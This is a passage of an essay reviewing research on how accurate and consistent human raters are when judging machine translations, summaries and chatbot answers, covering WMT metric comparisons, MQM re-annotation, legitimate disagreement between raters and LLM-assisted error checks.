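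Proietti and colleagues warn that a metric's higher rank may show only that it more closely matches a particular protocol or rater's style. They cite a metric whose developers reached exceptionally high agreement by fitting it to the individual raters. Their data allow a partial check, because they treated each of three expert groups in turn as the truth for 376 English–German segments from 2023. The metric MetricX-23-XXL matched the three groups on 61.7%, 64.6% and 61.3% of pairs, while no two expert groups matched each other on more than about 60%. A metric that had learned only one group's quirks would not have matched all three this well. MetricX-23-XXL could still have learned habits that the groups share, since its developers trained it on earlier human ratings.

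The segment-level measure may put people at a disadvantage. The English–Spanish ranking included a control metric that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. This metric can be right only about ties, and it reached 61.0%, which means that about 61% of the pairs had equal MQM scores. The ESA raters reached 63.8%, less than 3 points above the control, and the best metric was only about 8 points above it.

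With the roles swapped and the ESA ratings taken as the truth, the MQM raters matched them on only 34.6% of pairs, although the same two sets of ratings had matched on 63.8% before. The difference probably comes from ties. The measure can turn small differences on a scale from 0 to 100 into ties, but it can't turn an MQM tie back into a difference. This makes the system-level results a fairer test of people against metrics.

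The 2023 English–German set, where the human raters did especially badly, had only 145 segments. Proietti and colleagues warn that its figures may be unreliable and suspect that some of the ratings were poor. When they left out three groups that had rated few segments, the set grew to 376 segments. The two remaining expert groups then finished in the top cluster for judging systems, one of them level with the best metric, but several metrics still beat both groups at judging single translations.

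Another control metric uses the translation but not the source, so it can assess fluency but cannot check the meaning. On the English–Spanish set, it did about as well as the ESA raters for systems and better for single translations. Proietti and colleagues suggest that the translations may have differed only in minor points of fluency, and conclude that it is too early to claim that metrics have reached human parity.

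### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

WMT's 2025 test texts were harder, and its organisers collected two ESA ratings of each translation for 14 language pairs. The second ratings arrived too late for the main ranking of quality scores. But in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used them as a human baseline for locating errors. They measured agreement with F1, which is 100 when two raters mark exactly the same characters with the same severities and falls when either marks something the other did not. The second human rater averaged 47.5, and the best program averaged 13.5.

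That average lead is large, but the results differ greatly between languages. The second rater scored 93.4 for English–Maasai and 78.0 for English–Arabic, where raters often marked whole segments as wrong because the system had invented text or used the wrong dialect. Two people can easily agree on such errors. The second rater scored only 12.0 for English–Japanese and 12.3 for English–Chinese, slightly above the best programs, at 10.1 and 8.9. Finding the same small errors in a mostly good translation seems to be nearly as hard for a second person as for a program.

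Lavie and colleagues saw a similar split when they looked for catastrophic translations, which they defined as those the first rater scored below 10. Where systems had often used the wrong language, dialect or script, the second rater identified these translations far better than any metric (for English–Serbian, an F1 of 86 against 74). For English–Icelandic and English–Russian, some metrics did better than the second rater. The second rater's F1 for Russian was only 13, so the two raters hardly ever gave such low scores to the same translations.

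People also seem to keep a clear advantage over metrics on unfamiliar subjects. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, tested metrics on texts about chemistry, a domain absent from the metrics' training data. Agreement was between 0.78 and 0.83 for the metrics and 0.96 among the human annotators. The researchers recommend reporting agreement among people alongside every metric's agreement with people, because a low figure for a metric could otherwise mean either that the metric is weak or that the raters disagree about the text.

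In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 when the company's own metric, TransRubric, scored each translation ten times. The report takes this as evidence that the metric is far more consistent, but ten runs of one metric resemble one person rating the same text ten times rather than ten people each rating it once. A biased metric can also repeat its mistakes consistently.

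The ten professional annotators' scores for a translation had an average variance of 286, compared with 459 in the 2019 ratings that Wei and Jia studied. The comparison is rough because the texts and raters were different, but the professionals' scores were less noisy than the earlier ratings and still far from error-free. If the professionals' errors were independent, a single score would typically be off by about 17 points and the average of ten by about 5.

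The Tencent team also had translation experts revise the ten annotators' scores, and used the average of the revised scores as the truth. The TransRubric metric put 59.9% of translation pairs in the right order, while the annotators averaged 54.7%, although three of the ten did slightly better than the metric. The annotators should have had an advantage, because the truth was based on their own scores. All these figures are low, since random guessing would get about half the pairs right, though annotators can also score two translations as equal, which a coin toss does not allow.

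Calling the spread in the ten annotators' scores "noise" assumes that they were all trying to measure the same thing. If one cared most about accuracy and another about how naturally the sentence read, part of the spread is a difference of opinion. Averaging the scores hides that difference without correcting any error.

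## The view that disagreement between raters is often legitimate

Some researchers think much of the spread in ratings isn't error. People read the same sentence differently and want different things from it, so two careful raters can give different ratings and both be right. If so, training raters until they agree throws away information about how readers react to a text.

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, came to this view after failing to get raters to agree. They were writing instructions for rating quiz questions about short paragraphs. Raters decided whether each question was grammatical, comprehensible and fluent, and scored its fit to the paragraph from 0 to 3. After each of three trial rounds, the researchers discussed the ratings and revised the instructions. In a final round with seven raters, chance-corrected agreement was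 still below 0.67 on every criterion, and the lowest figure was 0.11.

Amidei and colleagues counted 133 disagreements across 100 questions, most of them written by people, and sorted the main causes into five kinds. These included differences in taste, as when British raters found "first published in what city?" awkward and preferred "which city". Other disagreements depended on what a rater knew. Raters who had watched *Doctor Who* understood "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" even though its words are in the wrong order. Raters also made different assumptions. "Which team finished the regular season?" seemed meaningless to those who assumed that every team finishes. Finally, raters drew different inferences. One paragraph said that a Bible was printed in Paris, but one rater refused to accept that as an answer to where it was published.

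Amidei and colleagues argue that instructions cannot remove differences between raters without distorting the task. If developers reward only text that everyone rates alike, their systems may produce language that is less varied than natural language.

The fifth kind of disagreement, attention to detail, fits this argument badly. One question asked about the "Palace of Four Windows", although the paragraph described the Palace of the Four Winds, and some raters didn't notice the difference, which is an oversight by any ordinary standard. The researchers also cite an experiment by Sampson and Babarczy, in which two experts analysed English grammar with a 449-page rulebook and still disagreed. But Sampson and Babarczy concluded that the experts disagreed mainly because they had difficulty following the rules, which sounds more like rating error than a legitimate difference.

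### Low agreement and the case for correlation

Researchers often judge agreement scores against a fixed scale. A common one, from Klaus Krippendorff, treats data as unusable if agreement is below 0.67 and as good if it is above 0.8. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, surveyed 135 papers from ten years of conferences on text generation and found that only 24 reported agreement. The average was 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.53 for Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) and 0.40 for Cohen's kappa. Each average comes from only four or five papers, and nine of the 24 used a coefficient that didn't suit their data. Still, strictly applying Krippendorff's scale would mean discarding most of these evaluations.

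Amidei and colleagues think that would be a mistake. In 2018 they proposed setting an expected range of agreement for each task. Agreement below the range would mean that the ratings were too unreliable to use, and agreement above it might mean that the instructions had left raters too little freedom. They suggested finding the limits by comparing agreement on simple and sophisticated text, but they gave no figures, so a researcher whose raters reach 0.4 still can't tell whether that is within the range.

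Their 2019 proposal is easier to apply: report correlation beside agreement. If one rater scores three texts 1, 2 and 3 and a stricter colleague's scores run one point lower throughout, they never agree, but they put the texts in the same order. Amidei and colleagues measured this with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of texts that two raters put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. In one dataset, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Kappa was 0.52, below Krippendorff's limit, but gamma was 0.98, so about 99 of every 100 pairs counted were in the same order. When the experts disagreed, the second was systematically more generous than the first, and the third more generous than the second.

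However, gamma overstates agreement between raters because it leaves out every pair of items that either rater scored as equal. In the quiz-question study, three native speakers judged fluency with a yes or no, and gamma was 1 although kappa was below 0.4. Gamma can be 1 even when raters disagree on most items. Suppose a lenient rater accepts nine of ten questions, and a strict rater accepts only two of those nine. They agree on three of the ten questions, but gamma is 1 because they never rank two questions in opposite orders.

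A high correlation between two raters also doesn't show that both are right. A rater who overlooks half the errors in every translation will rank the translations much as a careful rater does. A high correlation is good evidence that the raters weren't guessing, but it doesn't show whether the more lenient one applied a different standard or missed errors.

### A spread of answers in place of one

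Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a broader case that covers most tasks in which people label language. Plank defines human label variation as plausible variation in annotation, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. For example, when someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," the answer could be read as yes or no. Plank also cites a study of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data.

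Plank accepts that some differences between raters are errors, caused by slips of attention among other things, and that it makes sense to assume a single right answer to a question such as whether "learn" is a verb. But researchers usually keep only the majority label or the average, so nobody can later check which differences were errors. Plank therefore asks them to publish each person's labels, and calls for more work on what separates an error from a hard case.

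Keeping only a pooled label can also distort tests of automatic judges. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), when human raters disagree, comparing language models with pooled labels often makes the models appear to match or surpass those raters.

One response is to train an automatic judge to predict how opinion will divide. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, had language models estimate the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer response B to response A. In one version, training used a single vote per pair and the reward

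$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the model's estimate and $y$ is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of voters prefer B, a model that always answers 1 earns 0.70 on average, while a model that answers 0.7 earns 0.79, the highest possible average. The model thus learns to report the split even though it never sees more than one vote on a pair.

With this training, one model's predictions were typically about 28 percentage points away from the actual share of votes, compared with 33 for the best untrained version. But the votes came from copies of Google's Gemini model, each told to play a randomly chosen persona, so the result is only weak evidence about how well a model can predict the spread of human opinion. Even with human votes, a predicted split would include people's mistakes. If three in ten raters overlooked *Schmalz* in the gardening sentence, a perfectly trained model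 would predict their votes too.

### The authenticity gap

Deciding which system is better requires combining the preferences of people who disagree, and most researchers do this by averaging scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, examine what averaging assumes about raters and conclude that average scores can misrepresent what raters prefer.

The reasoning comes from economics. A text generation system resembles a lottery whose prizes are texts, and a rating estimates a text's utility, meaning how good it is for that rater. Averaging the ratings estimates the lottery's expected utility. The average shows which system the rater prefers only if the rater always prefers the one with higher expected utility, and people often don't. For example, a company might reject a chatbot that very occasionally swears at customers, no matter how good its average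 reply is.

Rating scales add another difficulty, because the step from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale may not mean as much to a rater as the step from 1 to 2. Even when the steps are equal, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater feels that system A's two stories are each worth 3.9, while system B's are worth 3.1 and 4.1. A is better on average, by 3.9 to 3.6. If the rater rounds up to whole numbers, A gets 4 and 4 while B gets 4 and 5, so B has the higher average.

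Averaging across raters requires their scales to be comparable as well. Imagine three people who score film subtitles from two systems from 0 to 100:

| | System A | System B | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 72 | 68 | A |
| Rater 2 | 65 | 60 | A |
| Rater 3 | 20 | 80 | B |
| Average | 52.3 | 69.3 | B |

Two of the three prefer A, but B has a much higher average because of the third rater. Now suppose this rater has the same opinions of the subtitles but is reluctant to use extreme scores, and gives A 62 and B 68. The averages become 66.3 for A and 65.3 for B, so A now has the higher average.

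The majority isn't necessarily right either. If the third rater noticed that A's subtitles repeatedly reverse the plot, the 60-point gap is important information that a majority vote discards. The scores alone don't show whether the rater had a serious objection or a habit of using the whole scale.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that the scores become comparable if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on what score each should get. They think this is achievable in translation, where researchers can show raters a correct and an incorrect version, and they note that WMT's protocol since 2017 follows many of their suggestions. It seems unachievable for stories, because a story can be excellent in too many ways. The objection is therefore weaker for translation than for most other kinds of text. It still applies to translation, though, because MQM's usual weights assume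 that a major error is as bad as five minor ones for every reader.

For open-ended text, they propose showing raters samples from both systems and asking how likely the raters would be to prefer one system to the other. They tried this on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. This method produced all five of the preferences they expected, while five-point ratings produced two. But three of the five expectations assumed that readers prefer stories from larger models, which is plausible but not certain.

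### Which judgments have a right answer

If a contract says that payment is due within 30 days and a summary says 60, the summary is wrong, whatever the reader's background or taste. Whether a translation has left out the clause "unless the buyer cancels" is also a matter of fact. But two native speakers can understand every word of "We regret the inconvenience" and still disagree about whether it sounds polite or cold.

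Many ratings combine both kinds of judgment. Two raters may agree that a clause is missing but disagree about how much it matters. MQM's severity levels keep these questions partly separate, but a single score from 0 to 100 merges them. Instructions can also settle a matter of taste. If a publisher's style guide requires British spelling, "color" is an error even if the rater prefers it.

The definition of rating error can accommodate legitimate disagreement if the instructions allow a set of ratings instead of exactly one. For the gardening sentence, on the scale from 0 to 6, that set might be 2 and 3. One rater can then give a 2 and another a 3 without either making an error, but a rater who misses the lard and gives a 5 has made one.

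How well experts agree can depend heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities, labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Kappa was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. The Endorse figure is very uncertain because there were so few replies (the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64), but a single agreement score for the whole study would have hidden the difference.

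### Telling an error from a difference of opinion

A rating alone may not show whether a rater made an error or had a legitimate reason to disagree. Amidei (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, gives the example of a biography that includes Frank Zappa's dates of birth (21 December 1940) and death (4 December 1993). Raters must decide whether the text clearly answers the question of whether he died at 53. One rater might say no because readers have to do the subtraction themselves, which is a defensible reading of "clearly", while another might say no because they got the subtraction wrong.

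Asking for reasons would separate these two people, and showing each rater the other's reasons is a natural next step. A rater who overlooked "Windows" will probably correct the rating as soon as a colleague points to the word, while one who dislikes "what city" probably won't budge. (MQM ratings improved when translators reviewed them, so at least some of the original differences were errors.)

But people also change their ratings to be agreeable. Amidei and colleagues describe a study in which three raters discussed their criteria over three rounds and reached agreement of up to 0.94. They point out that a different group might have settled on different answers. It would be safer to show raters the reasons privately, without revealing how many people share them, and to include a few bad reasons to see how easily raters change their ratings.

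Researchers can also ask the same person to repeat a rating later. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two language-model responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases for meaning, 18 for form and 16 for overall similarity. Between a fifth and a third of the ratings therefore changed even though the rater and the text were the same, and such changes are hard to defend as personal style. The sample is small, and most of the changes may have been only one point.

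Repeating the ratings detects random error better than systematic error, because a rater who wrongly believes that *Schmalz* means chard will accept that translation again next month.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests a way to separate what raters notice from what they like. The researchers asked language models which of two texts was better and asked about the texts' attributes. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute judgments, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. A small study with seven human raters showed the same pattern. Two people who agree that one reply is more formal but choose different replies probably differ in taste, whereas a disagreement about whether a reply contains a certain fact suggests that one of them made an error.

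Finally, groups of raters may consistently differ from each other. If British raters consistently prefer "which city", the difference is unlikely to come from random slips. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. But a group can also share a mistake. Crowd workers seem to prefer literal translations, and even if that preference is stable, it doesn't make a free translation worse.

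### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for stable differences among experts and then asked the experts to explain them. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They practised together for 90 minutes, then independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

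Differences between the replies explained only about 27% of the variance in the ratings. The rest came from disagreement and other error, much of it in a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. Random errors would have made A's score higher and lower about equally often.

The largest gap was on boundaries, or how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13, with C giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. In interviews, C said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that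 none of them holds.

For boundaries, this is convincing evidence that C wasn't careless. But the instructions may have been part of the problem. Adding a sentence on whether replies must include an explicit reminder would probably have brought the two sets of scores much closer. Psychiatrists could still disagree about whether the rule was good, but that would be a dispute about what to measure. Whether or not C's scores are legitimate, they are of little use for comparing systems on this factor, because C gave almost every reply the same score.

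The evidence for a coherent outlook behind all of C's ratings is weaker. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores for potential harm to mean that C found the replies more dangerous than the others did. Yet the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, so high scores would mean that C found the replies safer. The interviews also took place after the rating, when people can easily find a principle to explain a score they gave in a hurry.

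Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists can't represent the profession, and that they couldn't check anyone's consistency because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin and keeping the ratings from different approaches separate. It would also help if each psychiatrist rated a few dozen replies again some weeks later, since a changed score would be hard to attribute to a clinical philosophy.

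## How many errors expert raters make

Someone who marks errors in a text can make two main kinds of mistake. An omission is a real error left unmarked, and a false alarm is a mark on something that is correct. In the gardening sentence, overlooking *Schmalz* would be an omission, and marking *Grünkohl*, the correct word for kale, would be a false alarm. To count either kind, someone has to decide what should have been marked. Researchers usually do this by having people review the finished ratings with more time, a colleague's marks, or suggestions from an AI model.

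Recall is the share of the real errors in a text that a rater marked, and precision is the share of the rater's marks that are real errors. If a text has 10 errors and a rater makes 8 marks, and 6 of those marks are correct, the rater has a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%.

### Translators who revised finished ratings

The most direct evidence about MQM comes from *MQM Re-Annotation*, in which Google researchers used news translations from WMT 2023. The data contained 13 German translations of each of 100 English segments, and 16 English translations of each of 247 Chinese segments. Three professional translators who regularly do MQM work had already marked errors in the translations. For each document, one of the three then reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. They could delete, change or add marks, and the researchers didn't tell them whose marks they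 were reviewing. Some of the translators also reviewed marks made by two automatic systems.

The table shows what the reviewers did for every 100 marks they were given.

| Marks under review | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, Chinese–English | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Their own, English–German | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| A colleague's, Chinese–English | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
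| A colleague's, English–German | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| An automatic system's, Chinese–English | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
| An automatic system's, English–German | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

For every 100 errors that translators first marked in the German versions, they deleted an average of 10 and added 41 when they reviewed their own work, which makes 131. About 90 of the 131 had been marked the first time, so by their own later judgement, translators had initially found about 69% of the errors. The same calculation gives 75% for Chinese–English. When a colleague did the reviewing, the figures were lower, at 59% for German and 56% for Chinese–English.

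The second reading may be no better than the first, because a person who has to review something may feel obliged to find fault with it, and some of the additions could be trivial. The Google researchers tested this by comparing people who had never seen each other's marks. Revision brought their ratings closer together, which arbitrary changes should not do. For English–German, the F1 for marked characters was between 32 and 35 before revision and between 38 and 39 when both sets of ratings had been revised. Two people who mark more text will overlap more by chance, so agreement on how translations rank is better evidence. That agreement also rose, from about 57% of pairs to about 65% for English–German and from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English.

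These gains suggest that many of the additions were real errors. But the revised ratings still disagreed on at least a third of the pairs. Some of that disagreement is probably legitimate, and some is presumably rating error that a second reading didn't remove.

### A test with planted marks

Reviewers might also trust the existing marks too much and leave false ones in place. To test this, the Google researchers planted false marks in one document per language pair. In each segment, they picked a word or two at random, avoiding anything the three original raters had marked, and labelled it a major error in a random category.

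The researchers expected reviewers to leave almost none of these planted random marks in place, but reviewers left 12.8% unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few reviewers left far more unchanged than the rest. One English–German reviewer, a professional translator who regularly did MQM work, left 78.8% unchanged and can hardly have been reading them. Without the planted marks, this reviewer would have seemed to agree strongly with a colleague.

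A few planted marks may have landed on real errors that all three raters had missed, though a random word is unlikely to be an error. The test covered only two documents, so the averages are rough.

Reviewers deleted 21% to 25% of a colleague's marks, but only 71% to 82% of the planted nonsense marks. If ordinary false alarms were as easy to spot as the planted ones, and if every deletion was right, about 30% of a colleague's marks would be false. Ordinary false alarms are probably harder to spot, because a rater believed they marked real errors, and this would raise the figure. But some deletions must reflect a difference in taste, as when one translator finds a phrase awkward and the next doesn't, and this would lower it.

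### Slower raters and seven times as many marks

The translators at Google started from existing annotations, whereas Popov and colleagues had people annotate from scratch, with no time limit. These raters evaluated eight Russian translations of each of 497 English segments from WMT 2024, one by a human translator and seven by the best-ranked systems. The professional translators used a protocol called RATE, which has about ten error categories, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The in-house evaluators used ESA, as WMT's own raters had.

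| | WMT's raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

(The professionals' total also includes 0.33 marks per segment for very slight or arguable problems, which count as neither major nor minor.)

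The evaluators and the professionals each marked nearly eight times as many major errors as WMT's raters did. The two groups marked about the same number of major errors, and the additional errors that the professionals marked were mostly minor.

Popov and colleagues also checked whether the groups had marked the same places. The professionals' marks covered 90% of the WMT raters' marks, while the WMT raters' marks covered only 21% of the professionals'. We would expect roughly this result if the professionals had found the same errors and many more. The 90% is inflated, though, because a segment in which WMT's raters marked nothing counts as fully covered. If they marked nothing in half of the segments, for example, the professionals would have covered 80% of the marks in the other half.

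The professionals covered 65% of the evaluators' marks, and the evaluators covered 52% of the professionals'. So the professionals left out about a third of what the evaluators had marked, even though they spent over six minutes on a segment. Either they missed these passages or they didn't consider them errors, and we can't tell which from the overlap figures.

The new ratings changed the ranking somewhat. By the scores from 0 to 100, WMT's raters had put the human translation third. The professionals put it first, by less than a tenth of a point, and moved Unbabel's system from second place to fourth. The last two places stayed the same. With scores calculated from the marks instead, the human translation went the other way, from first place with WMT's raters to third with the professionals and fourth with the evaluators. Its average penalty rose from about 1 point to more than 9. (Most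 of the researchers work for Yandex, whose own system was among the eight, but the professionals left it in fifth place on the 100-point scale.)

The bigger change was in how clearly the ratings separated the eight versions. On the 100-point scale, WMT's ratings of these segments divided the versions into only two significantly different groups, while the evaluators' ratings gave six and the professionals' gave seven. This is consistent with careful raters making fewer random errors, though a bias shared by the raters could have the same effect.

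It is hard to say what caused these differences, because the professionals differed from WMT's raters in training, time, protocol and interface. Even the evaluators differed from WMT's raters in both skill and time, and nobody assigned the times at random. WMT's raters might have found far more errors if they had spent six minutes, or people who are good at finding errors might take longer because they have more to mark.

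Nobody in this study checked how many of the extra marks were justified. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that annotation quality "cannot be objectively measured" and that they have to rely on indirect signs, such as how long people took and how much their marks overlapped. When three evaluators independently rated the same segments, the marks of any two overlapped by 59%.

Other recent work suggests that professional raters agree least about which segments have no errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares independent rounds of MQM rating from WMT 2023. The F1 between two rounds was 45 for major errors, 33 for minor errors and only 10 for segments without any errors, so when one translator thought a segment was perfect, another had usually marked something in it. The segments were long, which gave raters many chances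 to miss a small flaw or to see one that wasn't there.

Errors sometimes seem to affect a whole batch of ratings. Almaghout and colleagues had professionals rate translations in 70 language pairs twice, with different raters each time. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the two rounds was close to zero or negative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that the other round was faulty. But the model and the raters it agreed with may have made the same mistakes, so this kind of result justifies inspecting a batch but not discarding it.

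### Errors that anyone can look up

People can reasonably disagree about many of the errors marked in a translation, but not about whether a basketball player scored 18 points. Thomson and Reiter (2020) took advantage of this in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. They asked annotators to mark and correct every false statement in 21 reports of basketball games that programs had written from match statistics.

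The annotators were crowd workers who had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report to qualify. Eighteen people tried, and the three who passed and took the job all watched or played basketball regularly. They found 418 errors in reports that averaged 289 words, or about 20 errors per report.

In 117 of the 418 cases, two of the three annotators marked an error that the third did not. The match records made it possible to check who was right. Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases and concluded that most were real errors that the third annotator had missed.

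Some errors were easier to miss than others. One annotator missed 20% of the wrong names, 23% of the wrong numbers, 34% of the wrong words (such as "strong" for a first half in which the team had played badly) and 9 of the 19 errors that depend on context. In one sample text, Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". "Added" makes Thomas sound like a teammate, but he played for the other side. A reader can check the 15 points against a table, but has to know or look up the teams to notice this error.

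The 117 cases mean that the three annotators each missed about 9% of the errors on average. The real share must be higher, because the final list of 418 errors includes only those that at least two annotators marked, and so leaves out any that two of them missed. The same rule hides false alarms that only one annotator marked.

Some disagreements between annotators came from ambiguous terms rather than mistakes. During trial runs, annotators disagreed about a sentence that praised the Bucks' "frontcourt", because some take the word to mean three players and others two.

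### Summaries that experts had passed

A summary can also be checked against its source, the article or story it summarises. Raters usually judge whether the summary is consistent, meaning that the source supports everything in it. The three SummEval experts, whose ratings Deriu and colleagues treated as close to an oracle's, judged the consistency of 1,600 news summaries.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the same summaries. At least one model disagreed with the experts' label in 242 cases, and two of the researchers reviewed the first 100 of these. They judged that the experts had passed 56 summaries that contained errors and faulted 22 that were sound. When both models disagreed with the experts, the researchers agreed with the models 87% of the time.

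The dataset labels a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5, so all three missed each of the 56 errors. The same rule makes false alarms more likely, since a single 4 is enough to label a summary inconsistent.

The share of summaries with errors rose from 18.4% to 20.5% after the corrections. These corrections cover only the 100 cases reviewed. If the other 142 needed corrections at the same rate, the share would be about 23.5%. Atasoy and colleagues repeated the review on 235 summaries from another expert-labelled set, QAGS-C. They found 16 omissions and 6 false alarms, and the share of summaries with errors rose from 51.9% to 56.2%.

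But the two researchers may not have been better judges than the three experts. The researchers came from computer science and had no background in this kind of work. They used their own ideas of what counts as unsupported, and they could see each model's reasons while they decided. They also judged that 73 of the 100 SummEval cases contained an error, so they may have been too ready to see one. The evidence is enough to show that the experts missed some errors, but I would be cautious about the exact number.

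Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found even more missed errors in DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with news summaries. The researchers had a language model suggest further errors, told it to suggest too many rather than too few, and then accepted or rejected each suggestion themselves. The number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the dataset labelled as consistent, 128 contained at least one error. The researchers dropped another 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether the suggested errors were real.

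Annotators also raised false alarms. One summary claimed that almost half of the school closures in Wales over the past decade were in rural areas. According to the article, rural areas had 89 of the 157 closures between 2006–07 and 2015–16. The original annotator rightly objected to "almost half", since 89 is more than half of 157, but also objected to "the past decade", which the dates support.

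Stories are harder to check than news because so much in them is implied. For *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues collected 96 summaries of short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. Three freelance annotators checked each summary sentence by sentence and found errors in 35 of them. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.85.

Three of the researchers, all experienced in this kind of checking, then read the summaries without seeing the annotators' labels. At first all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they discussed the rest until they agreed. The experts did better than the annotators overall. They found errors in 19 summaries that the annotators had passed, but missed errors in 11 that the annotators had caught.

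In a third round, new annotators looked at possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. Subbiah and colleagues checked the results and merged all three sets, which gave 60 summaries with errors. The first annotators had caught 35 of these, the experts 43, and the annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions 50. Only this last group noticed the error in a summary in which a man turns down the main character and calls her a Karen. In the story, the man's husband calls her that.

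GPT-4's suggestions also led annotators to wrongly fault 15 summaries. In one story, a curse on a father ruins his daughter's life, and GPT-4 flagged a summary for describing the daughter as a victim of the curse. The annotators agreed, although the daughter complains in the story of being cursed. The study can't show how many false alarms the experts or the first annotators raised, because the researchers accepted every error that either group reported.

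### Medical answers from chatbots

The lowest recall comes from medicine. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and divided them into short passages. The first annotators were medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers. At least two of them judged each of 1,741 passages, and only six passages were judged to contain an error by everyone who rated them.

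GPT-5 then looked for errors as well. Wherever the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, a medical expert and a professional fact-checker each made a separate decision. A first annotator had a precision of 87% but a recall of only 21% against the medical experts' decisions, missing about four in five errors. Against the fact-checkers' decisions, precision was 75% and recall 20%. Recall was low in all three groups of annotators, including the medical professionals.

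Some of these omissions were serious. In 35% of their first judgements, made before they had read anyone's comments, the medical experts judged that the passage contained a major error. The first annotators had also rated each answer as a whole, but these ratings were little help in finding such passages. Among short answers in which every passage turned out to contain an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

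Still, a recall of 21% probably understates how well the annotators did. The experts and fact-checkers counted problems that the original instructions had left out, such as missing information and false references. An annotator who ignored those was following the instructions and made no rating error in the sense used here. Cecil and Freedman also warn that a compelling but incorrect comment might sway the people who make the final decision. Those people often disagreed with each other. Two medical experts judging the same passage gave the same answer 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 67% of the time.

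The same approach found errors that specialists had missed when they checked MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Medical experts reviewed passages that GPT-5 had flagged but the specialists had not, and agreed with 78% of the flags. Some of these errors were harmless, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around the fetus), but others could have hurt someone, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. The specialists were looking for errors that could cause clinical harm, so marking the harmless ones may not have been part of their task.

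### Omissions, false alarms and the missing answer key

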